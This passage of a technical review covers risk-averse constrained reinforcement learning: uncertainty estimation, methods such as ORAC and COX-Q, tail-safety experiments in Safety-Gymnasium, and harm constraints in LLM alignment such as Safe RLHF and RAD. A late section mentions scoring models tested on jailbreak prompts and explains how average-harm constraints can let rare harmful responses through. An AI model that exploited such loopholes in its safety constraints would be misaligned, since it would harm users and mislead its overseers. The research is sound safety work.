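The first term is the variance due to chance and the second is that due to ignorance. Suppose the failure rate is known to be 5% at one corner, while at another it is equally likely to be 0 or 10%. The total variance is 0.0475 at both. All of it is due to chance at the first corner, while at the second, 0.045 is due to chance and 0.0025 to ignorance.

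This makes no difference for a single visit, because the robot has a 5% chance of failing at either corner. Over 100 visits, it can expect about 5 failures at the known corner, and either none or about 10 at the uncertain one. Chance tends to average out over many visits, but an error in the estimate affects every visit until the robot uses the data it collects there to correct it.

### How an agent can represent its ignorance

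A common approach is to train an ensemble of critics on the same data, each starting from different random weights. The critics should agree where data are plentiful, but they tend to differ where data are scarce because their predictions there depend more on the starting weights. With quantile critics, the spread within each prediction represents chance, and disagreement between critics represents lack of knowledge. For a well-explored route that costs 100 in 10% of episodes, every critic should predict the same wide distribution. For an unexplored route, one critic might predict a cost of 5 in every episode and another a cost of 25.

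Posterior sampling instead starts from a range of possible explanations and weights each by how well it fits the data. If every failure rate is equally plausible at the outset, one failure in 20 visits leaves a 95% range of about 1% to 24%. The agent can draw a rate from this range and act as if it were true. A neural network has far too many weights to do this exactly. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* approximates it by adding random noise to each training update:

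$$\phi \leftarrow \phi - \eta\,\nabla U(\phi) + \sqrt{2\eta\tau}\;\xi$$

Here φ is the critic's weights, U measures how badly they fit the data, η is the step size, ξ is standard Gaussian noise and τ sets its strength. The weights keep moving among settings that fit reasonably well instead of settling on one. The method adjusts the update for faster learning, so the samples are only approximate. With τ set to 10⁻⁸, the noise is very small, so the critics may vary much less than the true uncertainty warrants.

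The method applies this noise only to its reward critics. It trains its single cost critic normally, because the noise made the cost quantiles unstable and led to constraint violations. The method therefore measures uncertainty due to lack of knowledge for reward but not for cost.

A third approach, used in CSC, is to deliberately overestimate the risk of unfamiliar actions. If an agent used the upper end of each confidence interval, its estimates would be 7% for the familiar corner and 25% for the new one. A 10% threshold would then allow the familiar corner and block the new one. This approach needs only one number per action, but an estimate of 25% could reflect either a known danger or a lack of data.

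### ORAC: averse to chance, optimistic about the unknown

Caution can stop an agent from learning that a route is safe. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* with GuardedMaze, a small maze with two routes to a goal. The long route always costs 4. The short route earns more reward and costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present, and the agent cannot see the guard in advance. The budget is 5. If the guard appears in 10% of episodes, the short route has a mean cost of 3.8 but a CVaR of 20 at α = 0.05, so a risk-averse agent should take the long route, but WCSAC often took neither. McCarthy and colleagues think it overestimated the cost of the long route and explored too little to correct the estimate.

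Their method, Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic (ORAC), extends WCSAC with an ensemble of two or five quantile cost critics. For each quantile k, it computes

$$\hat q_k = \mu_k - \beta_C\,\sigma_k$$

where μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation of the critics' predictions, and β_C sets the degree of optimism. Averaging the highest of these adjusted quantiles gives an optimistic CVaR. The agent still looks only at the worst outcomes, but assumes that they are milder than the average critic predicts.

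If one critic predicts 10 for a quantile and another predicts 30, the mean is 20 and the standard deviation is 10. With β_C = 1, the adjusted value is 10, the lower prediction. With β_C = 2, the setting in GuardedMaze, it is 0, which is lower than either prediction. Critics are likely to disagree most where data are scarcest, so the adjustment can remove much of the tail that WCSAC was meant to avoid.

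For reward, ORAC adds a multiple of the disagreement instead of subtracting it. It then shifts the policy's average action a limited distance in the direction that most increases the optimistic reward minus the weighted optimistic CVaR. The weight is λ plus the optimistic CVaR minus the budget. With λ = 3 and a budget of 5, the weight is 2 if that CVaR is 4, and 5 if it is 7. The shift affects only which data the agent collects, and it shrinks to zero by the end of training. ORAC still updates the policy and λ using WCSAC's risk-averse estimates.

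In GuardedMaze, when the guard appeared in 15% of episodes, ORAC learned the long route in all ten runs and WCSAC in six. At 10%, ORAC learned it in eight runs and WCSAC in three. The combined difference, 18 of 20 runs against 9 of 20, is unlikely to be due to chance. WCSAC had the same number of cost critics, so ORAC's advantage did not come simply from having an ensemble. But McCarthy and colleagues also had to add a small bonus in one corner of the maze to encourage exploration of the long route.

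The gains were smaller in Safety-Gymnasium. With a budget of 10 and α = 0.5, ORAC had a CVaR of 9.6 on PointButton1, compared with 11.9 for WCSAC, but its reward was slightly lower. On PointGoal1, the agents were almost equal. At α = 0.25, both exceeded the budget on PointButton1, with a CVaR of 12.7 for ORAC and 11.4 for WCSAC. Most of these differences are within the variation between runs. Lowering β_C, which controls the degree of optimism, from 1 to 0.5 raised ORAC's CVaR on PointButton1 to 14.3 at α = 0.5, although only four runs used that setting.

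Results from CityLearn, a simulated building, show more clearly how optimism and caution can work together. The agent has to keep the building comfortable during random power cuts. It cannot change how often they happen, but it can learn to store energy beforehand. At α = 0.05, ORAC and WCSAC had CVaRs of 703 and 700, both within the budget of 720, and ORAC earned more reward. During power cuts, the temperature was outside the comfort band 65% of the time with ORAC and 70% with WCSAC.

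An agent can be averse to chance and optimistic about the unknown without contradiction if exploration does only temporary harm. Suppose an unfamiliar route has a fixed cost of either 4 or 20, and the agent doesn't know which. One trial will tell it, with at most one bad episode. But if a route has a guard in 10% of episodes, taking it 1,000 times will lead to roughly 100 bad episodes, however well the agent knows the route.

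Optimism becomes dangerous when a single failure is unacceptable or when a few trials reveal little. If a route fails in 1% of visits, the agent needs about 300 visits for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Until it sees one, the route appears safe. McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that ORAC does not guarantee safe exploration and is meant only to produce a policy that is safe at deployment.

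### COX-Q: limiting the cost of exploration

In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) try to control the cost of exploration as well. Their method, COX-Q, has five quantile critics for cost and five for reward. It measures disagreement as ORAC does, but uses optimism only to choose the direction of exploration. If the mean cost estimate is within the budget, the agent explores towards higher reward. If the estimate is over the budget, the agent looks for a direction that neither lowers the optimistic reward nor raises the optimistic cost.

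The mean cost estimate, without any optimism, then limits how far the action can move:

$$\text{step} = \min\left(\text{maximum step},\ \frac{d - \bar Q_C}{g}\right)$$

Here Q̄_C is the mean estimate at the policy's usual action, and g is how fast the estimate rises in the chosen direction. If the estimate is 6, the budget is 10 and g is 2, the step can be at most 2. If the estimate is already over the budget and would rise further, the step is zero. In most tasks, COX-Q also reduces the maximum step when recent costs are too high.

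On the navigation tasks, COX-Q handles lack of knowledge by exploring with a low estimate of CVaR but training its policy and λ with a high one. It can therefore try actions during exploration that are too uncertain for the final policy.

In the clearest comparison, Li and colleagues tested COX-Q against ORAC-style exploration and CAL in SMARTS, a driving simulator. CAL uses scalar critics and deliberately high cost estimates. The table gives the number of collisions and off-road events during training, and the number of collisions in 2,000 test runs per scenario.

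| Scenario | Training: CAL | Training: ORAC | Training: COX-Q | Test: CAL | Test: ORAC | Test: COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 1,544 | 3,215 | 1,665 | 186 | 97 | 99 |
| Intersection | 739 | 3,589 | 1,123 | 23 | 18 | 12 |
| T-junction | 1,675 | 3,837 | 1,794 | 36 | 28 | 21 |

ORAC-style exploration caused 2.7 times as many unsafe events in training as CAL. COX-Q avoided most of this increase, but CAL still had the fewest unsafe training events in every scenario. In the tests, COX-Q had about half as many collisions as CAL. ORAC's test result for overtaking is less impressive than it looks, because its car ran out of time in 887 of the 2,000 runs, while COX-Q's car never did.

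These results favour COX-Q if training takes place in a simulator, and CAL if every training collision damages a real car. The evidence is limited, since each method had only one training run per scenario. Li and colleagues also had to write their own version of ORAC because its code was not available.

On the Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, the exploration method made little difference. Costs were rare there, and the critics underestimated them early in training, which led to violations. Li and colleagues conclude that this was the main obstacle. They also doubt their measure of ignorance, because COX-Q trains all its critics on a shared pool of quantiles, which may make their estimates too similar in unfamiliar states. Any ensemble has this weakness to some degree. If the stored data contain no failures, all five critics may predict zero risk with little disagreement.

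### What a Gaussian variance measures

Günster, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, say that their distributional model estimates "total uncertainty". The model predicts a feasibility value, the discounted sum of the sizes of all future constraint violations. For each state, a neural network outputs a Gaussian mean and variance for this sum. A controller with an approximate model of the robot's motion then adjusts the policy's actions to keep the estimated CVaR below a threshold.

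The variance comes from the same kind of recursion as in WCSAC, so it measures aleatoric uncertainty, which is how much the total varies under the current policy. In a world without chance, the correct variance is zero everywhere, including in places the robot has never visited. The method has no ensemble or other way to measure how reliable the network's estimate is.

One of the paper's tasks contains a less obvious form of chance. A wheeled robot has to avoid another robot with a moving arm, but it cannot observe the arm's joints. An extra sensor would remove this uncertainty, but more episodes would not. By the definition used here, the uncertainty is aleatoric, even though it comes from missing information.

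A variance estimate can still accidentally reflect lack of knowledge during training. Suppose the next state is certain to lead to a future cost of 10, but the network's current mean for the present state is only 6. With no immediate cost or discounting, an update that subtracts the square of the current mean gives a variance of 10² − 6² = 64, although the true variance is zero. This error disappears once the mean is correct. It is also an unreliable warning of lack of knowledge, because a mean that is too high gives a negative variance.

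The published formula for CVaR multiplies by the variance where it should use the standard deviation. This is probably a misprint, because the formula as printed would give about 1,590 instead of 62.6 for the policy whose cost is 100 in 10% of episodes.

In the task with the moving arm, the method was safer and performed better than the alternatives. Günster and colleagues attribute its collision avoidance mainly to the controller's use of the robot's dynamics, so the result doesn't show much about how useful the variance is. They also tried a quantile network, which did slightly worse on performance and safety. The Gaussian version predicted more uncertainty, which may have given it a larger safety margin. They had also tuned the settings for the Gaussian version.

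### How wrong the tail can be

A critic can describe most outcomes well and still be badly wrong about the tail. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* gives a bound on this error. Let e(u) be the difference between the true and predicted costs at quantile u, and let δ be its root-mean-square size over the whole distribution:

$$\delta^2 = \int_0^1 e(u)^2\,du$$

The error in CVaR is the average of e(u) over the worst fraction α of outcomes. An average cannot be larger in size than the root-mean-square over the same stretch, so

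$$|\text{CVaR error}| = \frac{1}{\alpha}\left|\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} e(u)\,du\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} e(u)^2\,du} \le \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\alpha}}$$

The last step holds because the squared error in the tail cannot exceed the total, δ². For δ = 5 and α = 0.1, the CVaR can be wrong by up to 5/√0.1 ≈ 15.8. By the same argument with α = 1, the mean can be wrong by at most 5.

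The bound is exact for a critic that is correct on 90% of outcomes and wrong by 15.8 on the rest. Its mean is off by only 1.6, a tenth of the error in CVaR. Designers should worry about this case because most of the data comes from the common outcomes.

With a budget of 25, keeping the estimated CVaR within the budget guarantees only that the true CVaR is at most 40.8. To guarantee a true CVaR of at most 25, the agent would have to keep its estimate below 9.2. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* derives this tighter budget but does not use it in its experiments. It argues that the bound is a worst case, δ is unknown, and the critic's training loss quickly became small. But the critic helps produce the targets for that loss, and all the data come from recorded steps, so a low loss can't show that the critic's estimates account for harms missing from the data.

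A limit on the mean would guarantee much less about the tail. If the estimated mean is 25 and may be wrong by 5, the true mean could be 30. All of that cost could fall in the worst 10% of episodes, which would give a CVaR of 300. The scalar critic may be more accurate, but it estimates only the mean.

The Langevin agent had the lowest mean cost on seven of ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks, including one tie. The main results do not include CVaR, so they do not show whether the agent was tail-safe. Each run had 30 test episodes, so the worst 10% would have been only three.

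### Rare harms and the choice of a conservative scalar

The agent in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* stores up to a million steps, or 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. Suppose each episode has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a cost of 500 and otherwise has a cost of 0. The true CVaR at α = 0.1 is 5. But there is a 37% chance that the store contains no high-cost episode, in which case the estimated CVaR is 0, and a 26% chance that it contains two or more, in which case the estimate is 10 or higher. A more expressive critic cannot correct this error, because the necessary data are missing.

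The problem can get worse as the agent improves, because newer, safer episodes replace the old failures in the store. Günster and colleagues therefore keep unsafe steps in a separate store and include some of them in every training batch. This helps the critic retain what it learned from past failures, but gives it no information about kinds of failure that have never occurred.

A conservative scalar may be the better choice when failures are rare but serious and the agent has to learn outside a simulator. If a failure also ends the episode, one number is enough to describe the risk, and the main concern is how far the estimate might be from the true failure rate. After 20 visits without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 14% at the 95% confidence level. About 60 such visits bring that upper limit down to 5%.

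An agent that blocks every action it is unsure about cannot learn about those actions by trying them. A conservative estimate is therefore most useful when the agent can practise in a simulator or under supervision, or when the actions it already knows are good enough for the task. Learning a distribution of costs is more useful when costs vary widely but large ones are common enough for the agent to see many examples.

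## Whether distributional estimates make trained agents safer

Large costs are frequent in Safety-Gymnasium, so a distributional critic should have enough examples of them to learn from. Tetteh and Fleming used the suite to find out which trained agents are tail-safe and what it takes to make them so. They tested every finished policy on 100 episodes with a cost budget of 25. During the test, the robot took the policy's average action at every step instead of drawing one at random, so most of the variation between episodes on the navigation tasks came from the layouts.

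### Five algorithms that limit expected cost

The first experiment covered three navigation tasks and five standard algorithms that limit expected cost. The algorithms were CPO, three Lagrangian methods and FOCOPS, another policy search method for constrained problems.

| Algorithm | Task | Runs | Return | Mean cost | Worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
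| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | PointGoal1 | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
| FOCOPS | PointButton1 | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointButton1 | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

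*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* reports that the worst 10% of episodes had an average cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Only CPO fits the title. Its mean cost of 19 was under the budget, and the ten worst episodes out of 100 account for 13.9 of that mean. In the other eight rows, the mean cost was over the budget, so an evaluator would have noticed without computing CVaR that those agents had failed the constraint they trained on.

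### Stricter constraints on navigation

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four families of stricter constraints in 38 training runs, 29 on PointGoal1 and 9 on PointButton1. Each run used a different configuration and a single random seed.

Thirteen runs used a critic that predicts whether a violation will occur, some of them with a rule like RESPO's for switching between reward and safety. Four added the remaining budget to the state, as Sauté RL does. Twelve kept SAC-Lagrangian's scalar cost critic but updated λ from the worst 10% of the last ten training episodes, which is a noisy signal because it comes from a single episode. The last nine used a critic with 32 quantiles and penalised the average of the highest quantiles.

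All four families failed in the same way. As the penalty on cost grew, return fell towards zero, while CVaR stayed above about 130 and often rose. Tetteh and Fleming tested 17 policies, one of them unconstrained, on PointGoal1 for the full 100 episodes, and none was tail-safe. On PointButton1, the two families they tried had a CVaR between 200 and 420 and almost no return.

This failure is stranger than a trade-off between reward and safety, because the agents in these runs gave up the reward and still spent well over 100 steps in hazards in their worst episodes. A robot that stood still outside every hazard on PointGoal1 would also earn almost no reward, but it would spend no steps in hazards. The agents had apparently not learned to avoid hazards at all, and a different measure of risk may not help much with that.

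Comparing the third and fourth families is close to a fair comparison of critics, because both updated λ from the tail of recent episodes and they differed mainly in whether the cost critic predicted one number or 32. Both failed completely, so the comparison can't show which critic is better.

### OQ-SAC: safe at speed, unsafe among hazards

Tetteh and Fleming also adapted ORAC into OQ-SAC (optimistic quantile-CVaR SAC). It has three reward critics and three cost critics, and each cost critic predicts 16 quantiles. As in ORAC, the agent explores optimistically, but its policy trains on the critics' average predictions. The penalty is λ times the mean of the four highest quantiles, which corresponds to α = 0.25 and is less risk-averse than the test's 0.1. The cost critics also train on high-cost steps more often, since the algorithm draws a quarter of each of their batches from the tenth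 of stored steps with the highest costs.

Most Lagrangian methods adjust λ during training, but here it stays fixed. In a one-seed trial with an adjustable λ, the final policy had a return of −628, while fixed values gave about 2,700 on the same task. But with λ fixed, training never compares the agent's cost with the budget, so the designer has to guess the right penalty for each task, which is what Ray and colleagues wanted to avoid.

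The test covered four navigation tasks and four locomotion tasks. In locomotion, a simulated legged robot earns reward for running, and each time step above a speed limit adds 1 to the cost. The table gives the average return and the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes. Most results come from three seeds.

| Task | OQ-SAC: return | Worst 10% | SAC-Lagrangian: return | Worst 10% | PPO-Lagrangian: return | Worst 10% |
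|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 3,255 | 597 | 3,146 | 581 |
| Hopper | 877 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 97 | 517 | 18 |
| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 6.1 | 171 | 15 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 6.8 | 551 | 54 |
| PointGoal2 | 4.6 | 358 | −0.2 | 475 | 5.5 | 297 |
| PointButton1 | 1.2 | 397 | −2.6 | 245 | 7.0 | 242 |
| CarButton1 | −0.7 | 468 | −0.3 | 331 | 4.0 | 419 |
| PointPush1 | −0.1 | 204 | 0.0 | 76 | 0.6 | 396 |

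OQ-SAC was tail-safe on every seed in HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant. On Walker2d it was tail-safe on four of five seeds, and the fifth had a CVaR of 28.3. SAC-Lagrangian, with its scalar critic, was tail-safe on every seed in Ant and Walker2d, though it had only three seeds on Walker2d, which makes that result easier to achieve. PPO-Lagrangian was unsafe on at least one seed in every task.

No method was tail-safe on any navigation task. OQ-SAC never had the lowest CVaR on those tasks, and it had the highest on the two button tasks. Its mean cost on PointPush1 was 20, within the budget, but nearly all of that cost came from the ten worst episodes.

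### What the ablation tested

Tetteh and Fleming tested which parts of OQ-SAC mattered by removing them one at a time on HalfCheetah and Hopper. One variant penalised the average of all 16 quantiles instead of the top four. The other kept the CVaR penalty but dropped the optimistic exploration. All versions were tail-safe on every seed.

| Variant | HalfCheetah: return | Worst 10% | Hopper: return | Worst 10% |
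|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full OQ-SAC | 2,868 | 0 | 877 | 1.0 |
| Mean-cost penalty | 2,948 | 0 | 1,246 | 0.5 |
| No optimistic exploration | 2,908 | 0 | 1,162 | 5.4 |

The agent therefore did not need a penalty on the tail to make the tail safe. This makes sense for a speed limit, because a robot that always runs slightly below the limit has no cost in any episode, so its mean cost and its CVaR are both zero. The penalty only has to be large enough to keep the robot below the limit. On HalfCheetah, the robot earns about 3 points per step and λ is 25, so the penalty for one step over the limit cancels the reward from about eight steps.

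The ablation does not show that a scalar critic would have done as well, because the mean-cost variant still learned 16 quantiles and only averaged them afterwards. It also kept the three cost critics, the extra training on high-cost steps and the fixed λ. A proper test would replace the quantile critics with critics that predict expected cost and change nothing else, but the ablation did not include one.

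In another experiment, Tetteh and Fleming trained two methods with scalar critics, SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian, using expected-cost targets of 25, 10 and 5, then tested them against the usual budget of 25. With a target of 10, SAC-Lagrangian was tail-safe on HalfCheetah with a return of 1,693, well below OQ-SAC's. With a target of 5, both methods were tail-safe on Hopper, with returns of 1,000 and 1,319, both above OQ-SAC's. PPO-Lagrangian was not tail-safe on HalfCheetah with any target. Each setting had one seed, and these are the best tail-safe results among the three targets, so they show that a scalar critic can produce a safe tail, but not that it does so reliably.

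A distributional critic did not guarantee tail safety. Tetteh and Fleming's own version of WCSAC, with a Gaussian critic and α = 0.1, was tail-safe on HalfCheetah and Ant, though its return on Ant was −683. Its CVaR was 34 on Walker2d and 180 on Hopper, where SAC-Lagrangian did better with 97. It used a fixed λ of 5, compared with 20 to 30 for OQ-SAC, so the weaker penalty may explain the result better than the Gaussian critic does.

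### Why only locomotion had safe tails

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that an agent can control its tail risk when it can often produce episodes that are both safe and high in return. In a further test of 200 episodes, OQ-SAC stayed within the budget in 100% of episodes on HalfCheetah and 99.5% on Walker2d, and the median return of the safe episodes was above 2,900 on both tasks. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes had almost no return. On PointButton1, some safe episodes had a high return, but only 7% of all episodes were safe.

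Much of this explanation follows from the definition of tail-safe. If the ten worst episodes out of 100 have an average cost of at most 25, at least one of the ten must be within the budget, and so must the other 90, whose costs are no higher. A tail-safe policy so defined has at least 91 safe episodes. If its mean return is also high, most of those episodes will usually have a high return. The explanation would be more useful if it could be used to predict, before training, which tasks allow such episodes. Tetteh and Fleming present it only as an association.

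They also varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1 to see whether tail costs could be controlled in an easier task. With one hazard, 90% of episodes were safe and the return was 27.9, but the CVaR was 40.9. With eight hazards, the return was still 26.8, but only 34% of episodes were safe and the CVaR was 177. With sixteen, the return fell to 6.8 and the CVaR reached 397. Two hazards gave an odd result, with a return of −0.4, 94% safe episodes and a CVaR of 116. The six unsafe episodes must have had an average cost of at least 177.

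These runs each used one seed and a λ of 0.06. At that value, 25 steps in a hazard take only about 1.5 points off a return of 27, so the robot had little incentive to avoid the hazard. The experiment doesn't show whether a higher λ would have made the one-hazard task safe.

The main weakness of the study is that every task with a safe tail was a locomotion task and every task without one was a navigation task. The two groups differ in many ways, any of which could explain why only one had safe tails. For example, a running robot directly controls the speed that determines its cost, while a navigating robot has to find a new path through each layout. The estimates are also noisy, since each CVaR averages only ten episodes and most results average three seeds.

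The layouts may also limit what a distributional critic can contribute. The critic estimates the distribution of future cost from one particular state. If the layout mostly determines how an episode goes, the cost from any one state varies little, even though it varies a lot between layouts, and the CVaR at each state is close to the mean. Quantile critics would then be less useful in navigation than the large episode tails suggest, but these experiments did not measure how much cost varied within a single layout.

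### When the agent uses only the mean

The mean-cost variant of OQ-SAC raises the older question of whether learning a distribution changes anything if the agent uses only its average. *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Castro and Bellemare, 2019) studied this by giving the same recorded steps to two learners, one that stores expected values and one that stores distributions.

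Distributional estimates usually don't make an agent safer if the learner keeps a separate entry for every state and action. For example, if the stored distribution has a mean of 10, the target distribution has a mean of 20, and the update mixes in 10% of the target, the new mean is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11. An ordinary update of the mean would give the same result. Putting the new distribution back on a fixed grid doesn't change its mean, because splitting a value between its two neighbours preserves the mean. An agent that learns the distribution will therefore behave identically to one that learns only the mean, if both choose actions by the mean. Lyle and colleagues point out that this rules out some popular explanations for the success of distributional methods, such as less noisy estimates.

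The equivalence also holds for some linear models, in which each prediction is a weighted sum of fixed features. It depends on the details of the update. It does not hold for neural networks, where changing one prediction also changes the features used for the others.

The experiments broadly matched this. On a 12 × 12 grid, one distributional version performed identically to ordinary Q-learning. On two control tasks, balancing a pole and swinging up a double pendulum, the linear distributional learners did worse than the ordinary one, especially when they had few features. With a small neural network, the distributional method C51 generally beat the ordinary method, DQN, though both ended at the same score on the pole task. A second distributional method did much worse than C51. Lyle and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes mainly from better learning in the early layers of the network,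 and from the way C51 turns its outputs into probabilities.

Later work has moved towards the same explanation. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) attributes the benefit to better representation learning, because an ordinary network only has to distinguish states with different expected values, while a distributional one must also distinguish states with the same mean and different spreads. This could explain why the quantile version of WCSAC had a lower cost than SAC-Lagrangian even at α = 1, where both limit the mean.

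The theory does not cover the quantile critics that most of the safety methods use. Even the mean of their estimates can differ from an expected-cost critic's, because they can miss rare costs. OQ-SAC's critics, which use 16 quantiles, can miss a cost that occurs with a probability below about 3%. The mean-cost variant could be safer because its network learned better features, or less safe because it misses rare costs. Only a comparison with a scalar critic could separate these effects.

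### Average harm in language models

Researchers have started to apply the same constraints to language models, which write a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A standard way to train these models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns from these comparisons to score new responses, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write responses with high scores.

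Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separate helpfulness from harm. Annotators rank responses on each independently and also label each response as safe or unsafe. A second model learns a harm score C from the safety data. Dai and colleagues call this score a cost, but it can be negative. Zero marks the boundary between safe and unsafe, and

$$\sigma(C) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-C}}$$

is the predicted probability that the response is more harmful than an imaginary one on the boundary. A score of 2 gives 88%, and a score of −2 gives 12%.

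Here, each response serves as an episode with a single score at the end. The difficulty of computing CVaR one step at a time therefore matters much less, because the trainer can score complete responses and look at the worst ones directly. The trainer still has to choose what to limit.

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to score at most 0, but they considered this too difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning. They limited the average score instead and adjusted a Lagrange multiplier according to a running average. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) makes the same substitution for much the same reason. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to images and text, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also start from a limit on the average.

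Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) object in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* that a constraint on the average harm score lets good responses offset bad ones. If nine responses score −3 and the tenth scores 20, the average is −0.7 and the constraint holds. The problem is worse for language models than for robots, whose costs are never negative. A robot's clean episodes can only dilute a bad one, but a language model can offset a more harmful response by lowering the scores of its harmless ones. If the nine safe responses improve to −5, the tenth can score up to 45.

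Safe RLHF still reduced harm a great deal. Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, over three rounds, and the share of its responses to the evaluation prompts that human annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Its helpfulness also improved. Some of the improvement may have come from new data, since from the second round the researchers also searched for prompts that made the model respond harmfully and added them to the training set. The experiments did not include a limit on the tail, so they don't show whether one would have prevented the remaining harmful responses.

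Any such limit also depends on the scoring model's accuracy. After the first round, the harm models classified only about 85% of test responses correctly as safe or unsafe. A constraint on the worst scores does not help prevent harmful responses that the model scores as safe.

### When the score itself is a distribution

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, changed the scoring model instead of the constraint. They studied hidden context, which is anything that affects people's judgements but does not appear in the model's input. For example, annotators judged helpfulness in half of the comparisons in a popular dataset and harmlessness in the other half. A scalar model trained on all of them has to combine two conflicting standards into one score.

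Their distributional model predicts a range of scores for each response. In one version, each score follows a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the model learns from comparisons in which people preferred response a to response b by minimising

$$-\ln \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Another version predicts a probability for each of several fixed scores.

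A wide distribution suggests that the standards conflict. Suppose a detailed answer to a dangerous question has a mean score of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, while a refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The detailed answer has the higher mean, but its 1% quantile (μ − 2.33σ) is −2.7, compared with −0.2 for the refusal, so a cautious scorer that uses this quantile ranks the refusal higher.

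Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. They paired each prompt with one safe and one harmful response and counted how often each model scored the harmful one higher. They also measured how often each model agreed with people about which of two ordinary responses was more helpful.

| Scoring model | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
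|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Gaussian, mean score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Gaussian, 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed scores, mean score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed scores, 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

This is the fairest comparison of scalar and distributional scores in this group of studies, because all five rows use the same training data. With the mean score, both distributional models did worse than the scalar one, and the improvement came entirely from using the low quantile. The reverse happened with OQ-SAC on two locomotion tasks, where the tail penalty made no difference to safety.

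The comparison is limited because the scalar model had to learn from mixed labels, whereas Safe RLHF separates helpfulness from harm and gives each its own scalar. A scalar model trained only on the harmlessness data scored the harmful response higher in only 3.7% of cases, though it judged helpfulness no better than chance. Siththaranjan and colleagues argue that a distribution is useful because designers often do not know which standard an annotator applied. They also did not use the scoring models to train a language model, so it is unclear how much safer the resulting responses would be.

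The spread in these predictions is aleatoric because the annotators would still disagree no matter how many comparisons they made. The uncertainty about the hidden arm joints in Günster and colleagues' robot task is also aleatoric.

### Training on the worst responses

Chaudhary and colleagues keep a scalar score but change which responses the model learns from. Their method, risk-averse RLHF, maximises the average score of the worst fraction α of responses. With α = 0.1 and a batch of 100, only ten responses would contribute to each update, and a model trained only on failures may never learn to produce good responses. They therefore start with a model already trained on good examples, use the whole batch at first, and gradually drop the better responses.

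They tested the method with GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older language models, on three tasks. One task was to continue a film review in a positive tone, and the other two were to continue possibly toxic text without toxicity. They report that the method did better than ordinary RLHF overall, with the largest gains on the most hostile prompts. For one very negative review that scored −2.99, the continuation from ordinary RLHF scored −1.50 and the risk-averse one scored 0.69. The ordinary RLHF baseline maximised the average score and had no safety constraint, so these results do not show that the method is better than Safe RLHF.

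In these experiments, the worst responses come largely from the hardest prompts, much as a robot's bad episodes come from difficult layouts. Training on those responses is therefore mostly training on hard prompts, which may be sensible but doesn't require a learned distribution.

The method also fixes α during training. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one model over many risk levels, so a user can choose the level of caution after training. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* did the same for other agents in 2019.

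### Limiting the whole distribution of harm

Several follow-ups to Safe RLHF replace its limit on the average score. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one of them, HC-RLHF, as giving a high-confidence safety guarantee. That guarantee still concerns the average score, so it protects against errors in estimating the average but does not limit the tail.

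Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, go further and compare whole distributions. The idea is that the trained model's harm scores should be no higher than those of a reference model at any quantile. Since that is hard to enforce exactly, their method, RAD, requires a minimum total improvement κ:

$$\int_0^1 \bigl(Q_{\text{ref}}(u) - Q_\pi(u)\bigr)^+\, du \;\ge\; \kappa$$

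Here Q_ref and Q_π are the quantile functions of the harm scores for the reference model and the trained model, and the superscript + means that only improvements count.

The integral leaves out every quantile that gets worse. Suppose that every response from the reference model scores 0, and that the trained model's responses score −20 in 90% of cases and 100 in the rest. The total improvement is 0.9 × 20 = 18, which satisfies a requirement of 10, although the worst 10% went from 0 to 100. The average is −8, so the model would have failed an ordinary limit of −10 on the average. The total improvement is always at least as large as the drop in the average, so this version of the constraint is looser than the one it replaces.

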